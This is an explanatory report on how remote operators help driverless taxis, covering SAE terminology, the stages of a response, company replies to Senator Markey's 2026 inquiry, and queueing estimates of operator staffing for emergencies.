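# Remote operator tools for driverless vehicles and response time in emergencies

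## How a driverless car gets human help, and the stages of a response

In early 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped on a road in Austin, Texas, in the path of an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. It stayed there until first responders steered it away by hand. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) describes the incident in a survey of cases in which driverless vehicles stopped in places where they caused harm.

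Companies that run driverless taxis staff remote operations centres. When a car's software cannot resolve a situation, an operator there can look through the car's cameras and help it proceed. A slow response in ordinary traffic annoys a passenger, but at an emergency scene it can prolong the time an ambulance or fire engine is held up. It therefore matters how much of the delay comes from the software, the queue for an operator, the data link and the operator's own thinking.

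### Why a safe stop can block a street

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016. An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together can do all of the driving on a sustained basis, which means steering, controlling speed, and watching and reacting to the road. Driving in this sense does not include choosing the destination. The standard defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 3 the ADS drives, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the ADS drives and handles its own failures without needing a person on standby, but only under the conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain streets, weather or hours. The standard calls these conditions the operational design domain.

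A Level 4 car that breaks down, or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The definition covers only crash risk, not obstruction, so a stop in the middle of the lane can qualify. A car sitting in a narrow street with its hazard lights flashing may therefore be working as designed. Depending on what has gone wrong, the car may stop in its current path, pull out of traffic or drive itself back to the depot.

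Engineers have begun to acknowledge that a "minimal risk" condition may not be safe. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe it as the least risky state the situation allows, which may still be a bad one in a motorway lane. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) likewise avoids the phrase "safe condition", because a stop is not safe if its risk exceeds what people accept. Kröger and Brettin write about privately owned cars and do not discuss ambulances, but their point that an acceptable stop can become unacceptable as the surrounding traffic changes is relevant here too.

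Tandon and colleagues argue that stopping a driverless car assumes that everyone else can adapt to a stationary object. Ordinary drivers mostly can, by waiting or going round it, but a fire engine may be too wide to get past. Police officers at an emergency scene also overrule signals and lane markings with gestures and spoken instructions, and an ADS that cannot follow these cannot detect that it should move. The cases in the survey come largely from press reports and public hearings, so they show that such blockages happen but not how often.

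A stopped car may be in a minimal risk condition, or it may be waiting for an answer while the ADS remains fully in charge of the driving. The two look the same from the pavement, but the car resumes driving differently from each. Under European Union rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition only after its own self-checks, a human operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin found that regulators and standards bodies have otherwise specified very little about how a stopped car should start again.

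### Advice and driving from a distance

SAE International defines remote assistance as a distant person giving "information or advice to an ADS-equipped vehicle in driverless operation" when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS continues to drive throughout. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops before an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In another, the assistant supplies a new path around roadworks. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS.

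Those definitions don't make clear whether an operator who draws a path on a screen, point by point, is advising or driving. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) propose classifying remote operation by where the operator's input enters the ADS. They divide the system's work into Sense (detecting what is around the car), Plan (deciding what to do about it) and Act (the controllers and the steering, throttle and brakes). Input to Sense or Plan is remote assistance, while input that goes straight to Act is remote driving. A person turning a steering wheel in an operations centre could therefore still be giving assistance, if the car's software treats the movement as a hint that a shadow ahead is harmless and then does its own driving.

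This seems the right place to draw the line, and it affects response time. Under remote assistance, the ADS still checks what it receives and may replan or refuse. German law requires the vehicle to verify any manoeuvre its "technical supervisor" suggests and to decline if someone would be at risk. The car may therefore stay put even if an operator answers at once. Assistance can also occupy an operator for longer than it takes to answer. If the operator tells the ADS that an object it has detected is no obstacle, the car may become less able to avoid a collision, and Shi and colleagues hold that the operator must then keep watching. Emergency scenes, with their hoses, cones and people on foot, are full of such objects.

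Some remote operators watch a vehicle continuously, while others wait for it to request help. SAE International illustrates the same difference for drivers by noting that a person can notice a telephone ringing without having been watching it. Germany's technical supervisor, for instance, need not observe a vehicle continuously and acts when it signals for support. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) prefer this arrangement for remote assistance and reserve continuous supervision for people with a safety-critical role, such as a remote driver or someone ready to press an emergency stop. In an emergency, an operator who has been watching may spot the ambulance before the software does, and already knows the street. But employing one such operator per car saves little compared with putting a driver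 in each.

### The stages of a response

Response time runs from the moment a vehicle needs to act until it has acted. To design an operator's screen in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine experts to describe the whole process, from self-driving to remote help and back, because they knew of no published account of it. The list here follows a similar sequence, with finer divisions where delays can occur.

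1. Recognition. The ADS registers that it needs help. AVSC (2023), the industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, uses the word "triggers" for the conditions that can prompt a request.
2. Waiting. The request stands in line until an operator is free. In the control-centre concept of *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), software first rates each request by urgency, vehicle type and other features, then matches it to the next suitable operator.
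3. Connection. The link opens. The vehicle compresses its camera and sensor data, the network carries them, and the operator's workstation turns them back into pictures. Some systems send data all the time, which shortens this stage.
4. Taking in the scene. The operator works out what is going on around the car.
5. Decision. The operator settles on an answer, a path or a manoeuvre.
6. Transmission. The command travels back to the vehicle.
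7. Execution. The ADS checks the command, plans the movement and makes it.

The recognition stage deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because response time starts when the car needs to act, which can be well before it requests help. If the software mistakes traffic stopped around an ambulance for an ordinary queue, response time is already passing, but operators who wait for requests have no reason to check on the car.

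The fourth stage depends on situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) studied it by showing ten people videos of driving scenes, stopping each one, and asking them to describe aloud what was happening and what could happen next. A driver in the vehicle builds up this picture over the whole journey, while a remote operator who has just accepted a request starts with none of it. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* calls such an operator "out of the loop", an established term, and warns that the delay while the picture forms could be hazardous and that time pressure makes it harder to form.

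Deciding what the car should do can also be difficult. Kröger and Brettin worked through several breakdowns as branching trees of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the cause had gone, whether the car could still move, and whether it was safer on the shoulder than back in traffic. Some branches left the operator with two unacceptable options, staying in a dangerous place or risking harm by moving. The trees came from brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants and contain no measurements, but they suggest that the operator's job involves more than telling the car to go.

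Because of latency, the delay in the data link, the operator sees the street as it was a moment earlier, and the car receives each command a moment after the operator sends it. In remote assistance, this may happen only once or twice in an exchange. A remote driver has to look, decide and send commands repeatedly while the car is moving, so the same delay is a much bigger problem.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US federal accident investigator, describes an exchange that shows most of the chain. In January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, which the company classes as Level 4, stopped for a school bus. Its software sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past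 the bus, whose stop arms were still out and whose red lights had been flashing. There was no crash. The agent gave the car wrong information at the Sense stage but did not steer it. Any measure of response time that excluded accuracy would have counted this as a completed response.

Psychologists use "reaction time" much more narrowly, for the interval between a stimulus and a person's response to it. Shi and colleagues describe the human side using a model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in which a person senses and perceives, holds the information in working memory, decides, and then carries out a response. Of the seven stages, this covers taking in the scene and deciding. It begins when the picture appears on the screen and ends when the operator presses the key. Everything before and after depends on software, staffing and networks. Training operators to answer twice as fast could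 hardly change the response time if most of it passed because nobody had picked up the car's request or the car never sent one.

### When responders step in themselves

The Austin ambulance got through by another route. A police officer, firefighter or paramedic who finds a car in the way can contact the company or move the car by hand.

When help depends on a call, the responder must first notice that the car is not going to move, find out how to reach the company, get through to a person, and explain which car is meant and where it should go. In the framework of Wolf and colleagues, emergency calls go first to a fleet manager, who oversees many vehicles and leaves detailed driving decisions to others. The fleet manager can then bring in a remote operator. From there the response follows the usual stages, in which someone has to connect to the car, take in the scene and decide what to do.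 A call lets a person at the scene identify the problem, but that person also has other work to do. Tandon and colleagues' main complaint about present arrangements is that responders have to make decisions within seconds, and overriding a car through a remote centre delays them and gives them another task.

Driving the car manually avoids the need for the remote operator's judgement and relies much less on the network. It is simple only if the vehicle lets a responder take it out of automated mode and the responder knows how. Companies can also send their own staff, whom Wolf and colleagues call field operators, to drive the vehicle manually until the automation can resume, or to take it away if it is defective. This helps little when an ambulance is already waiting and the field operator is across town.

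Because of this second route, response time needs to be paired with clearance time, which runs from the moment a vehicle blocks responders until the way is free. If a car has been stuck for a long time before an ambulance turns into the street, the response may be slow but the clearance quick. An operator may also respond promptly but move the car only a metre, which completes the response and leaves the ambulance blocked. When a firefighter drives the car away, clearance time ends even if the remote operator's command never arrived. Clearance time is what matters to the patient in the ambulance, but response time is more useful for finding which part of the system to repair, provided that the time taken by each stage is known.

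### What the operator sees and what the public sees

"Transparency" has two largely unrelated meanings in discussions of remote operation. One, interface transparency, is how much the operator's screen shows of what the ADS perceives, what it intends and what it is unsure about. A plain video feed has almost none, while a screen that also outlines the objects the ADS has detected, draws its planned path and marks the object it cannot classify has a good deal. It is unclear whether the extra information speeds up the operator, since it might reveal the problem at a glance or just be one more thing to read. Wolf and Diermeyer had their experts rate each item of information separately for each phase of the process, because something useful during monitoring could be clutter during a manoeuvre.

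Public information about how remote operation works is incomplete. Wolf and Diermeyer note that the driverless taxi developers Cruise, Motional and Zoox have shown interfaces that place an abstract picture of the road and detected objects beside the video, but that none has published its complete screen, probably for competitive reasons. Tandon and colleagues found that public and private bodies keep separate systems and report incidents inconsistently, which makes it difficult to see how often any stage of a response fails. Federal investigators published the wording of the school-bus prompt, but their preliminary account does not describe what else the agent had on the screen.

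## What company documents say about the tools and who uses them

Much of what the public knows about remote operators comes from a Senate inquiry. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions to seven American developers of driverless vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked what their operators can do, where they work, how quickly they respond and how often vehicles need them. All seven companies replied. His staff published the letters in one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), the reply from Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) presents the staff's conclusions and also draws on follow-up correspondence. The companies supplied the figures themselves, and they were writing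 to a critic of their industry.

### One Waymo session

Waymo's blog post *Fleet response* (May 2024) describes the operator's screen, and the company still referred Markey to it in 2026. In one example, a car approaches roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern. The ADS cannot determine which lane they close, so it sends a question. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the system then matches the request with an available agent certified for that type of task.

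The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras beside a 3D graphic of what the ADS has detected, and can rewind the feeds to see how the situation arose. Waymo doesn't mention displaying confidence levels for these detections.

The agent can tell the car which lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The ADS does not have to act on the advice immediately. Waymo describes a car that held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car reversed to make space, the agent proposed a way back into traffic, and the car took it. Another Waymo example is closer to an emergency. On a blocked, narrow street, an agent helps a car use a private driveway, which the software normally avoids, so that a truck can get through.

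Waymo says its ADS sends requests for help even when it could proceed confidently, and that it resolves the "vast majority" of them before an agent replies. If an agent's advice doesn't work, the car may stop and wait for roadside staff to collect it. Otherwise, the agent returns to a common pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

All seven companies told Markey that their software would disregard dangerous advice. This claim is more plausible for a proposed path, which the ADS can check for obstacles, than for an answer to a question. If the ADS sends an operator a question because it can't identify an object, it has little to check the reply against, and it did not reject the wrong answer about a school bus. Markey's office cites that case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances.

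### Who answers the request

At a Senate hearing the day after Markey sent his questions, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines. Peña said that the agents "provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles", according to SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Two weeks later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that, as of 17 February, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half of the agents work in two Philippine cities, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

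Dividing the 3,000 vehicles by the number of agents gives about 43 vehicles per agent, but this is a poor measure of workload. Some of the vehicles are parked or charging at any moment, and agents can take only the kinds of request they are certified to handle. The ratio is also out of date. Waymo's November 2026 recall of its whole driverless fleet covered 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The February staffing figure may have changed too.

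Emergencies go to the Event Response Team, a smaller group of Waymo's most experienced agents, all based in the United States. They deal with collisions, talk to police and passengers, arrange towing and collect the data that regulators require. Waymo doesn't say how many of them are on duty. If the staff on shift are split between countries in the same proportion as the whole workforce, the number cannot be much above 35, and it may be far lower, since the American centres also employ ordinary agents. Waymo's letter also doesn't explain how a session is transferred from an ordinary agent to the team. A car that misclassifies an emergency scene as a traffic jam could well send its first request to an agent who isn't certified to deal with the fire brigade.

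The team has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo told Markey that nobody had ever used this tool outside training, and it maintains that none of its staff can drive a car remotely. Whether the tool counts as remote driving under the test Shi and colleagues propose would depend on whether the ADS still plans the movement, which is not clear from the letter. Waymo reserves the tool for high-speed roads, so it is little help to an ambulance on a city street.

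### What Waymo's delay figures cover

Waymo gives its median one-way latency as about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. An exchange needs at least one trip in each direction, so the link adds roughly 0.3 seconds with an agent in Michigan and 0.5 seconds with one in the Philippines. Markey's office treats the difference as a safety problem and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it concedes that no study or federal standard has established an equivalent limit for remote assistance. The extra 0.2 seconds hardly matters for a car that has already stopped in front of an ambulance, so latency is a weak objection to answering American requests from overseas. Markey's other objections, cybersecurity and the lack of US driving licences, may be good ones.

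Markey had asked for the average and worst-case times from when a vehicle makes a request to when a human begins to deal with it, and from the human's instruction to when the vehicle carries it out. In its reply, Waymo defines latency as transmission time alone and expressly excludes the time taken to assign, review and answer a request. On the whole exchange, Waymo says only that the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds".

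Waymo says that average includes transmission and the agent's review, but doesn't say whether it also includes time spent waiting for a free agent. It seems to cover every kind of request, including checks on whether someone is still in the car or has left a mess. Blocked fire engines are rare, so a few of these cases could take several minutes each without noticeably changing an average made up mostly of quick checks.

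The medians have a similar weakness, because they don't show how much longer the slower half of transmissions take. Waymo says that operators must escalate when delay becomes significant and that a car with an unstable connection will look for a safe place to pull over, but it doesn't say how often either happens. More importantly for emergencies, Waymo's average covers only the time from request to advice, so it leaves out recognition and execution.

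Waymo presumably could report more, since it logs every interaction and judges its agents on correctness and handling time. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the remote assistance programme in 2025 and, according to Waymo, found that it followed the industry consortium's best practice. Waymo's summary of the audit describes checks on training, daily operations and the distinction between assistance and driving, but contains no response times.

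### Tesla's remote driving and the other five companies

Tesla's letter to Markey says its remote operators may drive a car directly, but only after other steps have failed. They start by giving advice or changing the route, and can then send small commands, such as nudging the car a short way forwards or backwards or restarting its systems. The car must be moving at no more than 2 mph when an operator takes control (elsewhere the letter says it must be stationary), and the software then caps its speed at 10 mph. The software also checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition before accepting any commands.

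Tesla justifies remote steering as a way to move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or company employee to reach it. But if operators must try every other option first, an ambulance may wait some time before anyone starts to steer. Tesla gave no figures for how long this process takes or how often operators end up steering.

The other five companies rule out remote driving, though their operators do different jobs. When a Motional car meets something unusual, it stops and sends an agent its proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. At an emergency scene, an agent may also direct the car to move or stop while staff assess the situation. May Mobility's agents suggest or approve choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Approving a good plan should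 be quicker than drawing one, but neither company has published times to confirm this.

Zoox gives its operators, called tacticians, access to the ADS's view of its surroundings, the sounds it picks up and its planned actions. The sound could help when a siren is audible before the emergency vehicle is visible. Zoox also monitors how busy its tacticians are and says it will call in more of them, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Taking cars out of service costs money, but it is one of the few measures in the letters that would directly shorten the wait for an operator.

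Nuro describes its operators' contribution as "limited, structured input" and gives little detail. Aurora's specialists can only advise its trucks. Asked about delay, the company said that safety doesn't depend on a reply. If nobody responds, it said, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. After that manoeuvre, the truck could still be in a fire crew's way.

The table combines the letters with the companies' later answers to Markey's office.

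| Company | Where operators work | Typical one-way latency | Slowest figure given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | Not published |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Not published | Not published |
| Zoox | United States | Not published | 333 ms |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Not published |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
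| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | Not published | Not published |

May Mobility has one of the fastest connections on the list, but its worst-case delay is at least three and a half times its normal delay, so a typical value alone isn't enough. Motional's delay differs by direction, probably because video contains much more data than a command. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), announcing the findings, referred to wide variation in "response times", but the published figures measure only the data link, so readers can't use them to tell which company would clear a street first.

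### Tools for police, fire and ambulance crews

First responders need their own tools when the car hasn't signaled for help or the remote operator cannot move it. Waymo publishes an emergency response guide and a protocol for dealing with police, and says it has trained more than 8,500 responders in person at over 75 agencies. Training matters because a manual is hard to consult during an incident. When the cars arrived in Culver City, California, the Culver City Police Department's *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace* (2024) gave officers some guidelines and referred them to a Waymo guidebook in the watch commander's office. An officer beside a stuck car would have to remember the guidebook's contents or radio someone to look them up.

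Waymo (2024) lists three features it developed with emergency officials in San Francisco and Phoenix: detection of emergency vehicles and sirens, response to hand signals, and a secure procedure for switching the car to manual driving. TÜV SÜD judged Waymo's first responder programme consistent with industry standards. Crews would mainly need the third feature when the first two fail, which evidently happens. According to Rivers, one of the faults behind the November 2026 recall was that cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

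Switching to manual driving takes time and still involves the company. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that an officer at the Austin shooting got into the front seat after about 30 seconds. He then took nearly a minute, while communicating with Waymo, to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo puts the whole episode at under three minutes. Those are good times, and may be close to the best this procedure can achieve, but the officer was able to reach the company and follow its instructions. A responder who had to wait for an answer would take longer, so manual driving doesn't entirely avoid the problem of staffing an operations centre.

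A Waymo spokesperson told the news site SFGATE, in a statement Futurism also carried, that first responders had asked for the ability to disengage the system. The company wants them to disengage it as little as possible and the car to leave the lane by itself where it can. Crews would presumably prefer that too, but they and Waymo disagree about how long crews should have to wait before they take the wheel.

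### How often operators step in

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its vehicles need human help. Waymo keeps detailed records of requests by city and time of day, which it uses to plan staffing, but it calls them trade secrets. It argues that competitors could use them to infer its engineering progress and expansion plans. Tesla also cited trade secrets. Nuro said that a detailed public answer could create security weaknesses or compromise privacy. May Mobility argued that the numbers would be misleading because companies have no standard way of counting.

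Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by March 2026. The company credits software improvements for the fall. These percentages don't show whether the total number of remote interactions rose or fell.

Markey's office replies that the public cannot judge claims about self-driving cars without knowing how much they rely on people. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told *Wired* that companies keep the numbers quiet because publishing them would show "how not-capable these systems really are", a remark quoted in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. She may be right about the motive, but that is hard to test while the companies withhold the figures. The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* objects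 to the tone of the controversy because Waymo had described its human helpers openly in 2024. Waymo did do so, which answers the charge that it hid the practice but not Markey's question about how often people intervene.

Waymo also argues that the raw number of requests isn't material, because the software resolves most of them before an agent does anything. That is a fair objection, but a company could meet it by publishing only the requests that a person answered, sorted by type, with the time each type took and the slowest cases included. Waymo and Zoox point to their openness about crashes, and neither asks regulators to keep its crash accounts confidential. But a car that holds up an ambulance without hitting anything wouldn't normally appear in a crash report.

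After the *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that staff at Cruise, a driverless taxi company that has since closed, intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, the company disclosed its own figures. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote on the forum Hacker News that Cruise cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time in complex urban areas, according to Gizmodo. The company then told CNBC that a session typically began every four to five miles. Vogt also said that the cars resolved many sessions before a human looked, that many others were quick confirmations "resolved in seconds", and that some took longer, according to Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023).

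Cruise also employed one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. This ratio and the share of time each car spent in a session can be used to estimate how busy the assistants were. Fifteen cars that each spend 2 per cent of their time in a session would occupy one assistant for 30 per cent of a shift, and twenty cars at 4 per cent would occupy one for 80 per cent. The true load was probably lower, because some sessions ended before anyone looked at them. Waymo has published its number of agents and the size of its fleet, but not how often its sessions occur or how long they last, so nobody outside the company can make the same estimate.

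## What calculation shows about delay and queues

Companies publish the delay of their data links and very little else about timing. Arithmetic can still show which delays are long enough to hold up an ambulance. The seven stages of a response add up like this:

*response time = recognition + waiting + connection + taking in the scene + decision + transmission + execution*

The sum simplifies real exchanges. A car can open its video link while its request is still in the queue, so waiting and connection may overlap. If the ADS rejects a suggested path, the operator has to look again, and the last four terms repeat.

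The terms differ greatly in size. Once the link is open, sending a picture one way and a command the other takes a fraction of a second. The operator probably needs seconds to understand the scene and answer a simple question, and longer to decide on a path through hoses and parked fire engines. Execution time depends on how far the car has to drive. Waiting and recognition have no natural upper limit, because every operator may be busy and the car may never detect that it needs help.

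### How far a car travels during the delay

At Waymo's median latencies, a round trip takes 0.3 seconds with an American centre and 0.5 with one abroad. Before the operator has had any time to think, a moving car covers these distances:

| Speed | 150 ms each way | 250 ms each way |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 6.7 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |

If someone steps into the road 10 metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph, the car reaches them in about three-quarters of a second. The link to an overseas centre would take up half a second. *Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) puts an attentive driver's reaction time at 200 to 300 milliseconds, which uses up the rest before the brakes take effect. An operator who has only just accepted the request needs much longer, because they must first work out what is going on, and the car travels another 13 metres every second they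 spend doing so.

Last-moment collision avoidance therefore has to happen on board. Hampshire and colleagues agree that asking a remote driver to step in is not viable when a crash is seconds away, and they note that sudden events made up 53.5 per cent of the disengagements Cruise reported in 2018. (A disengagement is an occasion when a test car leaves automated mode, usually because its safety driver takes over.)

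One proposal is to avoid the delay by asking operators for help before the car needs it. The car would predict trouble 10 to 30 seconds ahead, a control centre would simulate several ways the scene might develop, and operators would choose a response to each. The car could then use the response that fitted what happened. The proposal's example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, whose software spent 4.7 seconds unable to identify her with confidence. The supporting experiments used simple, fully controlled laboratory problems, so the idea is still far from ready for city streets. It also depends on the software predicting that it will need help.

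Signal delay adds no travel distance when the car is stationary. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) makes the same point about remote assistance in general, where the car ideally stops somewhere safe before asking for help. Even ten exchanges with an overseas agent would add only five seconds in total.

Sending more data also adds little to the response time. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed messages of different sizes over a public 5G network. About 25 megabytes of raw images took 800 to 1,000 milliseconds, while a 40-kilobyte message listing the lanes, the nearby objects and the car's planned path took 80 to 200 milliseconds. The difference would be serious for someone steering the car remotely, but an emergency crew waiting behind a parked taxi would hardly notice it.

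### The line for an operator

The waiting stage is harder to estimate because it depends on what the other cars are doing. Call centres have the same problem and use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to decide how many people to employ.

Suppose a centre has $m$ agents, and requests arrive at an average rate of $\lambda$ a minute. Each agent can deal with $\mu$ requests a minute, so the average handling time is $1/\mu$. The load, $a = \lambda/\mu$, is the number of agents busy on average, and the utilisation is $a/m$, the share of their time they spend on requests. If the load reaches the number of agents, the line grows without limit. Below that point, the Erlang C formula gives the chance that a new request finds everyone busy and has to wait:

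$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{a^m}{m!}\,\dfrac{m}{m-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{a^i}{i!} + \dfrac{a^m}{m!}\,\dfrac{m}{m-a}}$$

The average wait among requests that have to wait is $1/(\mu(m-a))$, which is the handling time divided by the number of spare agents.

The formula assumes that each agent serves one request at a time, as in the control centre that Wolf and colleagues describe, where a remote operator handles one vehicle at a time. It also assumes that handling times vary randomly around a steady average and, most importantly here, that requests arrive independently of one another.

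### An illustrative centre

In the following case, the 70 agents match Waymo's staffing in February 2026, but the request rates and the 30-second handling time are invented.

If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute. When 50 requests arrive per minute, 25 agents are busy on average, and the chance that a request has to wait is less than one in a trillion. At 112 requests a minute, the agents are busy 80 per cent of the time and about 5 per cent of requests wait. At 130 a minute, the agents are busy 93 per cent of the time and roughly 44 per cent of requests wait, for an average of six seconds. A large pool of agents can therefore run close to its limit with only short waits, provided the requests are independent.

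Suppose that 1,600 cars each send a request at the same moment, that all 70 agents are free, and that every request takes exactly 30 seconds. The agents work through the requests in 23 rounds. The last car waits 11 minutes for an agent and gets its answer half a minute later. The average wait is about five and a half minutes. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Its last column assumes that ordinary requests keep arriving after the burst.

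| Case | Agents busy at ordinary times | Last car in the burst gets its answer | Backlog clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 agents, 30 seconds a request | 25 of 70 | 11 min 30 s | about 18 min |
| Half the agents | 25 of 35 | 23 min | about 80 min |
| Half the handling time | 12.5 of 70 | 5 min 45 s | about 7 min |
| Half the requests, in the burst and at ordinary times | 12.5 of 70 | 6 min | about 7 min |

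Halving the staff to 35 agents would have little effect on a normal day, when about 4 per cent of requests would wait, for an average of three seconds. In the burst, the last car would wait twice as long and the centre would take more than four times as long to recover, because 35 agents can handle only 20 requests a minute beyond the usual 50.

Halving the number of requests has nearly the same effect as halving the handling time, and it also keeps 800 cars out of the queue. A company can do this by raising its software's confidence so that it requests help less often, but the software may then proceed without help in some cases where it needed it.

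The handling-time row is also relevant to the design of the operator's screen. If extra information added ten seconds of reading to each request, the last car would get its answer nearly four minutes later. If the information made the problem obvious and saved 15 seconds per request, the last car would get its answer almost six minutes sooner. A difference in handling time that is too small to matter in a single session can therefore matter a great deal in a burst of requests, but only if the answers are equally good.

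Treating the handling time as fixed is probably optimistic. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways of guiding cars through roadworks and found that operators left requests unattended for longer as the number of simultaneous requests rose. With four requests at once, this delay was longest on average and varied most between operators.

### Published staffing estimates

Goodall used Erlang C to estimate how many operators could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle had an ADS. For the rate of requests, Goodall used Waymo's 2018 disengagement rate in California, one per 397 hours of driving. At five minutes a request, the country would need 19,072 operators to cover two 12-hour shifts a day with days off. It would need 4,074 at one minute a request and 37,538 at ten. Tightening the acceptable failure rate from one in a hundred per hour to one in a billion had much less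 effect, raising the number of operators by only 6.3 per cent.

Hampshire and colleagues calculated how many operators each city would need. They assumed that 10 per cent of vehicles were driverless, that each needed help once every 11,000 miles, and that each request took ten minutes. For the New York area at its busiest hour, 103 operators would be enough to ensure that no more than one request in a thousand arrived when all were busy and went unanswered. If requests could wait instead, meeting the same target would require 107 operators.

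In their figures for Buffalo, a much smaller city, the choice of target matters more than it seems to in New York. Thirteen operators keep the chance of waiting to one in a thousand, but a car that does have to wait would wait more than a minute, because in a small centre where each task takes ten minutes, an operator is unlikely to come free soon. Reducing that wait to 20 seconds on average would take 35 operators. The target for average wait seems better for emergencies, since an ambulance crew held up by a waiting car gets no benefit from the other 999 requests being answered at once.

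Both estimates rely on a weak input, the rate at which test cars disengage. Goodall acknowledges that a disengagement is not a request for remote assistance, and requests seem to be far more common. Cruise reported one disengagement per 5,205 miles in 2018, but in 2023 it said that a remote session typically began every four to five miles. The years and the cars differ, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold. Many of the remote sessions were very short, so the difference in operator workload is smaller than the difference in frequency. The totals are better read as showing how staffing needs change with the inputs than as forecasts of how many people a real fleet needs.

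Remote driving needs many more people, because a single trip can occupy an operator from start to finish. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that losses from waiting rose steeply once there were fewer than 0.6 remote drivers per truck. At that ratio, 70 remote drivers could handle about 117 trucks.

### Requests that arrive together

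Emergencies violate the assumption that requests for help arrive independently. Hampshire and colleagues give the example of a tree across a road, where the first car to reach it and the cars behind all ask for help at almost the same time. A large fire or power cut does this on a larger scale, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when Waymo's requests backed up. Operators may also find the scene harder to interpret than usual, so each request takes longer to answer while the queue is growing.

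To allow for clustering, they recalculated their staffing with a measure called peakedness, which is the variance of the number of requests in progress divided by its mean when there are enough operators that no request waits. Independent requests have a peakedness of 1. Raising it to 4, which they call "highly bursty", increases the number of operators needed from 102 to 122 in New York and from 12 to 18 in Buffalo. Clustering therefore requires 50 per cent more staff at the smaller centre but only 20 per cent more at the larger one, which is a good argument for sharing operators between cities.

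Those increases look manageable because a peakedness of 4 is quite mild. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019), a more mathematical paper by some of the same people, gives the mean and variance for requests that arrive in groups of fixed size $n$. Dividing the variance by the mean gives a peakedness of $(n+1)/2$, so a value of 4 corresponds to groups of seven, such as seven cars stopped behind a fallen tree. An event that stops several hundred cars is far outside the range of the city tables.

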